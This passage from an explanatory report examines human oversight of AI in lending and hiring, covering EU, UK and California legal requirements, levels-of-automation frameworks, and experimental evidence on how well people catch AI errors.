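
The subsidiary's duties can depend heavily on how the supplier words the instructions. If the supplier specifies that an officer needs at least eight minutes per application, a firm that allows five is not following the instructions. But almost any staffing level complies with an instruction that says only "trained staff should review outputs". A supplier selling to cost-conscious lenders has some reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

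The supplier and the lender can fill some of these gaps with a contract, but the Act does not require them to have one on oversight. It does require a written agreement between a provider and the companies that supply parts of its system, such as the maker of a language model that summarises applicants' payslips. The lender is not a party to that agreement and may never see it.

The lender should therefore negotiate a contract that gives its overseers what they need. Its officers need to see the payslip beside the AI summary. Its validator needs error rates for applicants like the lender's, and a copy of the system on which she can run test cases. The system owner needs notice before an update changes the recommendations. The contract should also guarantee that the lender's own supervisor can pause the system without calling the supplier, and that the lender can extract records of overrides.

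If the subsidiary sold the system under its own brand or substantially modified it, it could become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original supplier would then generally have to give the subsidiary technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. A lender that remains a deployer has no equivalent right to that access, so whether it gets access depends on its bargaining power. If the supplier refuses, a small lender may have to choose another product.

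### When the AI Act's duties apply

The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, recruitment and education. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The rules would have applied to credit assessment from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU's reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for assessing compliance.

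A system already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply falls under them only after a significant change in its design. The Irish subsidiary could therefore install its system in November 2027 and run it unchanged without falling under Articles 14 and 26. If retraining the model on new borrowers counts as a significant design change, it would bring the system under the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

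The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Firms used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The literacy duty covers AI systems generally, so it does not replace the stricter requirement that high-risk systems have competent overseers. Of the two, only the literacy duty applies to the subsidiary's loan officers until December 2027.

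### Standards on human oversight

The missing technical standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose) can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. European standards bodies originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in EN 18229-1. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, still cited the standard under a title covering all three. The guideline offers practical recommendations until the standards are ready.

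The standards bodies have since moved human oversight from Part 1 to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. The Part 1 draft released for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. The German standards body published the Part 3 draft as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Because Part 3 is still a draft, following it does not yet give a provider any legal presumption of compliance.

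Part 3 is more concrete than Article 14 about what can go wrong. It has sections on how quickly a person must react, overloaded overseers, cases where nobody could intervene in real time, and testing for automation bias. It also distinguishes between reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. If the final version sets a pass mark for the automation bias test, suppliers would have a measured requirement that the Act lacks. The Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), describes the document as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Lenders that buy their systems may therefore find it less useful than suppliers do.

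An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also in preparation. It reached the draft stage in November 2025 and is meant for all types of organisation. As its title indicates, it offers guidance, so it will probably help firms design oversight more than it will help auditors prove that oversight is inadequate.

### Whether a person really decides

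A system can be high-risk under the AI Act however many people check its outputs, but under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), much depends on whether a person took part in the decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a loan can. A firm may still fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the firm must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

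Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a firm can't avoid Article 22 by having someone simply click "approve". Oversight has to be meaningful, and the person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who sees only an AI summary of the applicant's finances would have trouble meeting the last condition.

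The Court of Justice of the EU extended Article 22 further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender had refused an applicant after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced information and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

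The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. The lender often does not know how the agency calculated the score and so cannot explain it to the applicant. If the agency could reply that it had decided nothing, the applicant would get no explanation from either company. This reasoning applies directly when the lender in the example buys a score from a credit agency. It is less clear how far it applies when the lender runs the scoring software itself, because the applicant can then demand an explanation from the firm that refused the loan.

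The judgment sets no percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score. It would be hard to choose one, because a high rate of agreement can mean either that officers are not thinking or that the system is usually right. At the lender, where 5% of recommendations are wrong, a perfect officer would accept 95% of them and an officer who read nothing would accept 100%. An officer who caught three of every five errors and changed no correct recommendations would accept 97%.

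### The UK and California tests

The British parent company falls under a newer version of the test. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, a firm must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The government can specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful.

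The UK also relaxed its limits on decisions made by automated means alone. A firm can generally make significant decisions this way, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health information. It must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The lender could therefore rely on these safeguards instead of having a person review applications before a decision.

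That would catch few of the 50 daily errors. With a refusal rate of 30%, the lender refuses 300 applicants a day. If one in ten asked for a review, staff would look at 30 cases. If wrongly refused applicants asked no more often than others, those 30 cases would include two or three of the 25 wrongful refusals. Customers who received a loan they could not afford would have little reason to contest the decision until they fell behind on their payments.

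In guidance on AI that predates the 2025 Act, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said that human reviewers should take an active part, weigh up the recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority and competence to go against it. The ICO also advised firms to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject outputs, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the outputs and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. This is closer to a test of what reviewers do than anything in the statute, though the ICO set no acceptable rate of agreement. It promised to update its guidance for the new Act.

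The most explicit definition of human involvement comes from California's privacy regulator, whose regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the firm generally has to notify people in advance, let them opt out or appeal to a person, and explain the decision on request. Firms already using technology this way must comply by 1 January 2027.

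California's rules count lending as a significant decision, but the state's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, so much of what a lender collects from loan applicants falls outside the rules. The rules would affect the lender more if it opened an office in California and used AI to choose among job applicants. A manager there who read the AI's ranking but none of the applications would not count as involved in the decision.

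### Capability without a measured level

The four regimes ask for similar qualities in a person but attach different consequences to them:

| Regime | Who must be named | What the person must know | What power they must have | What must be recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The deployer assigns one or more overseers | The system's limits, the risk of automation bias and how to read outputs | To disregard, override or reverse outputs and stop the system | System logs, usually for at least six months |
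| GDPR, Article 22 | No named person, but someone must be available to intervene when the safeguards apply | Enough to judge the case on all relevant data (regulators' guidelines) | To change the decision (regulators' guidelines) | The degree of human involvement, in the firm's impact assessment (regulators' guidelines) |
| UK, 2025 Act | No named person, but someone must be available to intervene | Enough to weigh up the recommendation (ICO guidance) | To go against the recommendation (ICO guidance) | How often reviewers accept or reject outputs, and why (ICO guidance) |
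| California regulations | A designated reviewer, if the firm offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | How to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | A risk assessment |

None of the four sets a minimum catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that overseers correct. The AI Act comes closest to prescribing a procedure in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

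Two lenders could therefore look identical to a regulator reading their documents. Both train their loan officers, give them a reject button and let a supervisor stop the system. The officers at one lender catch 40 of the 50 daily errors, while those at the other, who have less time and a bonus for speed, catch five. The second lender might fail a thorough inquiry into whether its officers had the "necessary support", but someone would first have to measure how many errors the officers at each lender catch.

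Lawmakers had reasons not to specify in the statute what share of errors overseers must catch. A missed error in a loan decision does different harm from one in a medical device, so a single rate for both would make little sense. Overseers could also raise their catch rate by rejecting far more outputs, including many correct ones.

These are good objections to one fixed number for every system, but a supervisor can still ask each firm to set and justify its own. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) presents Article 14 as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists. To find out whether a loan officer understands the system's limits, or notices when she is relying on it too much, the inspector has to watch her work or test her on cases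 with known answers.

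## Ways of dividing decisions between people and AI

The lender's 1,000 daily applications have already passed an automated identity check, which compares each applicant's selfie with a passport photo. Suppose the check turns away another 40 people a day, and five of them are genuine customers who no longer look like their passport photos. Loan officers won't correct those five mistakes, because the applications never reach them. Later, software pays out approved loans while a supervisor watches the totals.

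The lender can truthfully say it has a human in the loop, but only for the credit decision. It has a human on the loop for payouts and nobody for failed identity checks. Mills warns that saying a person remains in the loop will not be enough. Firms will have to specify what the person should do, what information the person receives and when the person can intervene.

### Levels of automation

Engineers in the 1970s also had to decide how to divide work between people and computers. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied shared control of remote underwater vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer deciding for itself whether to act and whether to tell anyone. At the time, people commonly described a system as either automated or not.

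The middle levels are the most useful for a firm. At level 5, the computer chooses an action but carries it out only if a person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless a person stops it in time, and at level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. If the lender's supervisor is away from her desk for an hour, a level 5 system leaves customers waiting for their loans, while a level 6 system sends the money because she hasn't stopped it.

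In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) rated automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, because a single rating cannot describe a system that does several kinds of work. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

At the lender, the AI gathers information by reading payslips, analyses it by estimating the chance of default, and recommends a decision. The first two functions are almost fully automatic, although the loan officer has the final say. If the AI misreads a payslip, she may make a sensible decision based on incorrect information about the applicant.

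Parasuraman and colleagues recommended judging a design first by its effect on human performance, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the harm a wrong action could cause. The lender would therefore first ask how automatic payslip reading affects the loan officer's work. It might save her two minutes per application, which she could spend on harder questions, or it might lead her to stop opening payslips.

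### Five roles for the person

More recently, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from the agent's abilities. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask permission before every step, or let a simple one run unattended if its task is narrow.

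Their main example is an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. A user acting as an operator plans the research and asks the agent for help, such as summarising a report. A collaborator divides the work with the agent, edits its contributions and can take over its tasks. When the user is a consultant, the agent leads and asks the user for advice. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to edit its work or take control.

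The agent contacts an approver only when it needs something, such as a password or permission for an important action. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise influence the work.

The roles correspond only roughly to in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements:

| Role | What the person must know | How much time they have | What they can still change | In or on the loop |
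|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | How to do the task without the AI | As long as the task allows, because the AI waits for instructions | Everything | In |
| Collaborator | How to do the task, and which parts the AI does badly | The length of the task, while the AI works in parallel | The plan, the AI's work and who does what | In for shared work, on for parts the AI does alone |
| Consultant | The goal, and enough about the subject to answer the AI's questions | Until the AI moves on to the next step | The direction of the work, through comments and pauses | Mostly on |
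| Approver | What could go wrong with the actions that need approval | Until the action is due, because the AI waits for an answer | Those actions only | In for those actions, on for the rest if someone is watching |
| Observer | What normal behaviour looks like | From the first sign of a fault until it does harm | Only whether the system keeps running | On |

An approver may never see most of what the AI does, because the role covers only actions listed as important. The loan officer checks every recommendation because her list includes every application. If the lender shortened the list to loans above £10,000, she would still be called an approver, but no person would look at most applicants' cases.

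Mills adapted the five roles for finance and applied them to particular jobs. A compliance analyst might first act as an operator, asking an AI to summarise a customer's identity file. Later, the AI might investigate suspicious activity and draft a report for the analyst to approve. In the observer role, people would watch for drift while the AI pursued investigations by itself. Mills found that most early uses in retail finance left people as operators or collaborators, although some coding tools had moved beyond those roles.

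Mills does not always use the level names as Feng and colleagues do. In parts of his review, a "consultant" is someone who decides after the AI has recommended an option. Elsewhere, the AI leads and the person gives guidance, which is closer to the original meaning. His conclusion that the Senior Managers Regime still works well at the consultant level is easier to accept if a person makes each decision than if the person only comments while the AI proceeds. Mills's observers can also step in when a system leaves its agreed limits, whereas Feng and colleagues give observers only an off-switch.

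*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, lists these roles alongside a scheme in which the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person asks. A supplier and a lender could therefore both agree to a "consultant" arrangement but disagree about whether the AI or the person is the consultant.

Firms may also find these labels in risk assessments. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a firm's own AI agents by risk, adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. A firm that uses such a scheme should state next to each label who may do what.

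### Criteria for choosing a configuration

Mills expects financial firms to automate more when tasks are routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls to actions that are high in value or matter to a customer's outcome. Feng and colleagues similarly suggest the operator role for high-stakes expert work and the approver role for large numbers of minor decisions. Besides harm, a firm has to consider how fast it must act, how many cases there are, whether a person could recognise an error, and whether the affected person could appeal. The choice is difficult when these considerations conflict.

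**Size and reversibility of harm.** Suppose an AI system offers to delete 5,000 of a firm's customer files that look like duplicates. There are too many to check comfortably, and a clerk would struggle to tell whether two J. Smiths at one address are the same person or a father and son. The firm could also learn of mistakes from customers who complain that their files have disappeared. These are reasons to let the AI proceed, but deletion is permanent. Rather than have a clerk approve each deletion, the firm would do better to keep the deleted files for 90 days so that it can restore any deleted by mistake.

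**Speed.** A bank's fraud system flags 20 suspicious transfers a day. The AI should block each one at once, because stolen money may be gone before an investigator opens the file, and the bank can release a blocked payment much more easily than it can recover a stolen one. An investigator should then review each block within minutes. Twenty cases are few enough for a person to check, and an experienced investigator could often recognise a wrongful block, which could leave a customer unable to complete a house purchase.

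**Volume.** An employer receives 20,000 applications for 100 jobs. Rejection matters to the applicants, who rarely learn enough to appeal, and a recruiter can spot an AI summary that leaves out a relevant qualification. The decisions are also not urgent. The employer can pay for 500 hours of reading, or 90 seconds per application. If a fair reading takes five minutes, the recruiters can read only 6,000 applications in that time.

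A wrongful rejection is no less harmful when there are many applications, so volume is a poor reason to let the AI reject the other 14,000. The employer could instead publish a few firm requirements, such as a particular licence, that both applicants and recruiters can check. If too many applications remain, it could close the vacancy earlier next time.

**Human approval catches errors only if the reviewer can recognise them.** An insurer uses a model to estimate flood risk for ten unusual houses a day. It has a week to answer, so there is time for a person to review each estimate. Review also seems worthwhile because a wrong estimate could leave a family without affordable cover, and homeowners have little prospect of a successful appeal. But an underwriter who sees an annual flood risk of 1.8% has no way of knowing that it should be 0.9%. Feng and colleagues point out that involving people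 can even make results worse when the information is too complex for them to understand.

The underwriter can still check that the model's inputs include the right address and the new flood wall. The insurer should give her that task and have a validator compare the model's estimates with actual floods across thousands of houses.

**Whether the affected person can appeal.** A lender's website uses AI to decide which of 200,000 daily visitors see an offer of a cheaper loan. Automating every choice seems reasonable because no employee could review them before the page loads, each omission does little harm, and the lender can show the offer next time. But the lender also needs an analyst to regularly compare the people who saw the offer with those who didn't, because visitors who never see it don't know they have anything to complain about. If the system consistently left out older customers,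 the lender could go years without receiving a complaint.

A firm can also test a configuration before adopting it. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent without help, then increasing the user's involvement until the agent reaches a chosen level of accuracy. The lender could do this with old applications whose correct outcomes it knows. A system that is 95% accurate may still be unacceptable if its errors in the other 5% of cases cause permanent harm, so the lender has to decide how much harm it will accept before it can use the test to determine how much human involvement it needs.

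### The lender's process, step by step

The same lender can reasonably choose a different configuration for each part of its process.

**Identity check.** Applicants expect an answer within a minute or so, and most selfies match, so the AI can accept clear matches by itself. It should not reject anyone. The 40 daily failures go to an identity officer, who has 12 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. She can ask for another document or arrange a video call, which gives the five genuine customers another chance to pass. She would have little chance of spotting a good forgery in a photograph the AI had accepted, so the lender has to rely on its validator to test the software with known forgeries and on the shift supervisor to notice sudden changes in the pass rate.

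**Affordability estimate.** The AI reads each applicant's payslips and bank statements, calculates how much money is left after regular bills, and estimates the chance of default. A person can see that the AI has misread a payslip but cannot tell by looking whether a 7% chance of default should be 8%. Two income checkers could compare the AI's income figure with the payslip and correct it if necessary before the application moves on. They would have just under a minute for each of the 1,000 applications. They would not see the AI's recommendation, so it could not influence them. The validator would test the default estimates against what past borrowers repaid.

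**Decision.** Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals can both do serious harm, and most applicants can wait a day for an answer. A loan officer can recognise at least some of the AI's errors, such as treating a one-off bonus as regular income. The lender should therefore keep the loan officer in the loop for refusals and also for approvals, because people who receive loans they cannot afford are unlikely to appeal. Whether five minutes is enough for a good review depends on how the lender designs it.

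**Payout.** The lender approves about 700 loans a day. Most payouts go to the account that the customer named in the application, and an employee would learn nothing by looking at the account number. The risk of fraud is greatest when the account details change after approval, because someone else may have taken over the application. If details change 14 times a day, a payments officer can spend 15 minutes phoning each customer and finish in three and a half hours. The software sends the other payouts automatically, and the shift supervisor can stop them all.

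The lender should use level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale for the 14 changed accounts, so that no money moves until the payments officer approves it. At level 6, payments would go out automatically unless she vetoed them in time, so a fraudulent one could go through on a day when she was off sick.

**Arrears contact.** When a borrower misses a payment, the AI can send the first reminder itself, because the wording is standard and the lender can apologise and correct its records if the payment was only late. A borrower who replies that she has lost her job needs an arrears adviser with the authority to agree to lower payments. The adviser leads the conversation and uses the AI only to find account details, which makes him an operator. He should also phone borrowers who miss two payments without replying, since those in the most trouble may be the least likely to reply.

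The lender now has an identity officer, income checkers, loan officers, a payments officer and an arrears adviser, and someone might call any of them "the human in the loop". They also depend on one another. A loan officer probably won't reopen a payslip she believes an income checker has read, and the income checker may hurry because a loan officer will see the application later. So the system owner has to tell each of them which facts nobody else will check.

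### The objection to levels

Some researchers think levels of automation are the wrong starting point. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the schemes are abstract and reveal little about how people perform in complex workplaces. They have studied operators in realistic simulators for many years, and they question the evidence that higher levels of automation have predictable effects on people.

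Much of that evidence comes from a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, only four of which included participants who were not students. Routine performance was better with more automation in one of those four, worse in another and not clearly different in the other two. Jamieson and Skraaning also tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. They found no relationship between the level of automation and task performance or workload, although operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation.

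The central finding of the 2014 analysis was that more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that a later paper by the same two critics had not properly tested this. An experiment can show how people cope with failures only if it includes some, so the nuclear result on routine performance cannot settle the question. But four mixed studies of people other than students are also a weak basis for predicting how a loan officer will behave.

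Practitioners have also had difficulty with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on several airlines that had written rigid levels into their policies for pilots. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which do not fit on a single scale. The airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a software architect from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

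The lender could run into the same problem if it replaced an old automatic credit score with an AI model. Mills observes that adding AI to an already automatic loan assessment leaves the human role unchanged, so the lender would stay at the same level. But the supervisor's work could become much harder, because the new model might fail in ways she has never seen. Similarly, two lenders could both call their payments officers approvers, even if one officer has 15 minutes and the customer's phone number and the other has 30 seconds and a button.

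These are good reasons not to use a level of automation to predict how many staff a firm needs or how well they will perform. Sheridan came to doubt that there could be a science of dividing work between people and machines. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as saying that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he wrote that the levels in the original paper were never meant to guide design.

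The levels and roles are still useful as shorthand when a firm ties them to a specific task and a named role. The lender's staff would learn very little from "Payouts are at level 5." The lender could instead write that the payments officer phones the customer before releasing money to a changed account, has 15 minutes for each call, and can hold the payment overnight if nobody answers. If changed accounts rose from 14 to 60 a day, the calls would take 15 hours a day, and the lender would know it needed a second payments officer or a different arrangement.

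## How well people catch AI errors

A loan officer with enough time and the authority to reject an AI's recommendation still has to notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested how well radiologists, recruiters, bankers and others do this. On average, people make better decisions with AI help than alone, but the combination does worse than the better of the two working alone. Results vary widely, and in some settings people have caught errors well.

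### Errors caught and correct outputs spoiled

An overseer's false override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that she wrongly changes. The catch rate does not count these mistakes. Suppose the lender's officers catch 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations each day, a catch rate of 60%, but also wrongly change 5% of the 950 correct ones, or about 48. The lender then ends the day with about 932 correct decisions instead of 950. To improve overall accuracy, the officers would need a false override rate below about 3%.

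The lender might still prefer the 932. If most of the 30 caught errors were loans that borrowers could not have repaid, and most of the 48 new ones were refusals of loans that another lender would approve, the officers may have prevented more harm than they caused. Experiments that report only overall accuracy count all mistakes equally, so they can't show whether review reduced harm.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways oversight can be effective. People can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or achieve synergy, where a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone. Synergy is the most demanding of the three, and much of the research tests for it. A firm that mainly worries about a few very harmful errors may not need it.

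### The average over 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

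People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If only accuracy mattered, it would have been better on average to find out which was stronger and let that one work alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

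Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A loan officer who could have reached the right answer herself can compare the AI's recommendation with her own judgment instead of guessing whether to trust it.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose among fixed options, as the lender's officers do (g = −0.27). They seemed to gain when people created something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19), but there were too few such results to rule out chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference.

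In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as at the lender. But the participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and the effects varied so much that the lender can't infer its own officers' performance from the average. It can check how accurate its officers are without the AI. If they would be right on 90% of applications and the AI is right on 95%, the lender is in the group where combining people and AI usually reduced accuracy.

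### Following wrong advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias can affect experts too. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions and were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. In the original paper, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues report that the least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time after a correct suggestion and 20% after a wrong one. The most experienced were right 82% of the time after a correct suggestion and 46% after a wrong one, so even they missed more than half of the AI's errors.

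Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied management consultants working with and without GPT-4, a model from 2023. One task combined a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, reports that consultants without AI solved it 84% of the time, compared with 60 to 70% for those with it. The researchers chose the task to be difficult for the AI, so the result shows how people can fail but is weak evidence of how often they do.

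Another large experiment found the opposite problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimates of the chance of each disease and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its estimates did not improve their average accuracy. The clinical history did. (Accuracy here means agreement with the combined judgement of five specialists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test.)

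The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's estimates, but by less than they should have. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. They did better with AI help when the AI was very confident, and worse when it was uncertain.

They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The lender's officers could easily make the same mistake. If the AI misreads a payslip and recommends approval, an officer may count the income and the recommendation as two reasons to approve, although both come from the same misread number.

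Given these errors, the economists calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. Moehring also studied fact-checkers who received AI help, and the results were again disappointing, according to MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025).

Warning every overseer about automation bias could therefore backfire. A radiologist who already gives the AI too little weight would become less accurate if training led her to trust it even less. Before a firm tries to correct its overseers, it needs to know whether they trust the AI too much or too little.

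### Professionals given discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play the applicants. In one task, which represented job performance, they added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, which represented repaying a loan, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much to return.

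The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. Some worked alone. Others received recommendations from a "fair" AI that disregarded gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and gave men and Germans higher grades. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

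The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This differs from the usual picture of people approving whatever the computer recommends, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe it as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice. The advice still changed the overall pattern of choices, because a small effect in the same direction adds up over thousands of decisions.

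Rejecting the biased generic AI's advice out of fairness could also cost participants money, because most would have earned more by following either AI than by relying on their own judgement. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment therefore tested whether people would act on a known bias at least as much as whether they could detect one.

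EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that individual oversight is not enough and that organisations also need to monitor outcomes. That seems right for discrimination, because a loan officer who reads one woman's application can't see that the system refuses women more often than similar men.

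Participants in a University of Washington experiment followed AI advice more readily than the Commission's professionals did. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, they picked three of five job candidates, four of whom were equally qualified, after seeing neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, and their choices mirrored the bias. They may have relied more on the advice because they had little else to help them choose between equally qualified candidates.

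### Less effort with a better system

People may also stop checking because checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this with a recruiter who can either accept the AI's advice without effort or spend effort C, measured as a share of the value of a correct decision, to find out the truth. If she thinks the chance that a candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C, she is unsure enough to check. Otherwise she follows the AI.

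Suppose a loan officer gets 1,000 AI recommendations a day, and properly checking one takes effort worth a tenth of a correct decision to her, so C is 0.1. If each recommendation had a 20% chance of being wrong, she would check them all and, in the model, catch all 200 errors. At 5%, she would check none and all 50 errors would go through, so the lender would end up with more wrong decisions despite using a better AI. At 1%, only ten would go through. Final accuracy is therefore U-shaped, high with a useless AI or a perfect one and lower in between. The model assumes that a check always finds the truth, so it overstates how well the officer would catch errors.

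Dell'Acqua tested the idea by having 181 professional recruiters each review 44 job applications and judge whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international skills survey, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was.

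The effect on effort was clear. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on an application, those with the 75% system about 30, and those with the 85% system about 19. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the 75% system and 74.4% with the 85% system. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance. On a second measure, which also counted how confident the recruiters were, those with the 75% system did better, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

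Collins also questions the cause, because the instructions praised the better AI more warmly, and that wording may have affected the recruiters as much as the accuracy figure did. He draws a different lesson, that recruiters with the better AI would have done better to accept all of its recommendations. It was right 85% of the time by itself, so for every 100 applications they changed about 11 more recommendations from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

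The results from the group with perfect advice support him. Those recruiters knew that their system was right more than 99% of the time, but they still departed from its advice in about 15% of cases, and every departure was a mistake. This gives a firm good reason to ask whether a person can add anything to the task, since a CV contains few clues to mathematical ability that an algorithm would miss. A firm should not buy a worse AI to keep its staff attentive on the basis of this experiment.

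### Rare errors and lost practice

As an AI system improves, its errors also become harder to find because people expect them less. The clearest measurements come from experiments on visual search, in which people look for an object in a cluttered picture, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, varied how often the object was there. The table shows how many objects people missed, and what would happen at the lender if its officers missed wrong recommendations at the same rates:

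| Share of pictures with the object | Objects missed | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Of these, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

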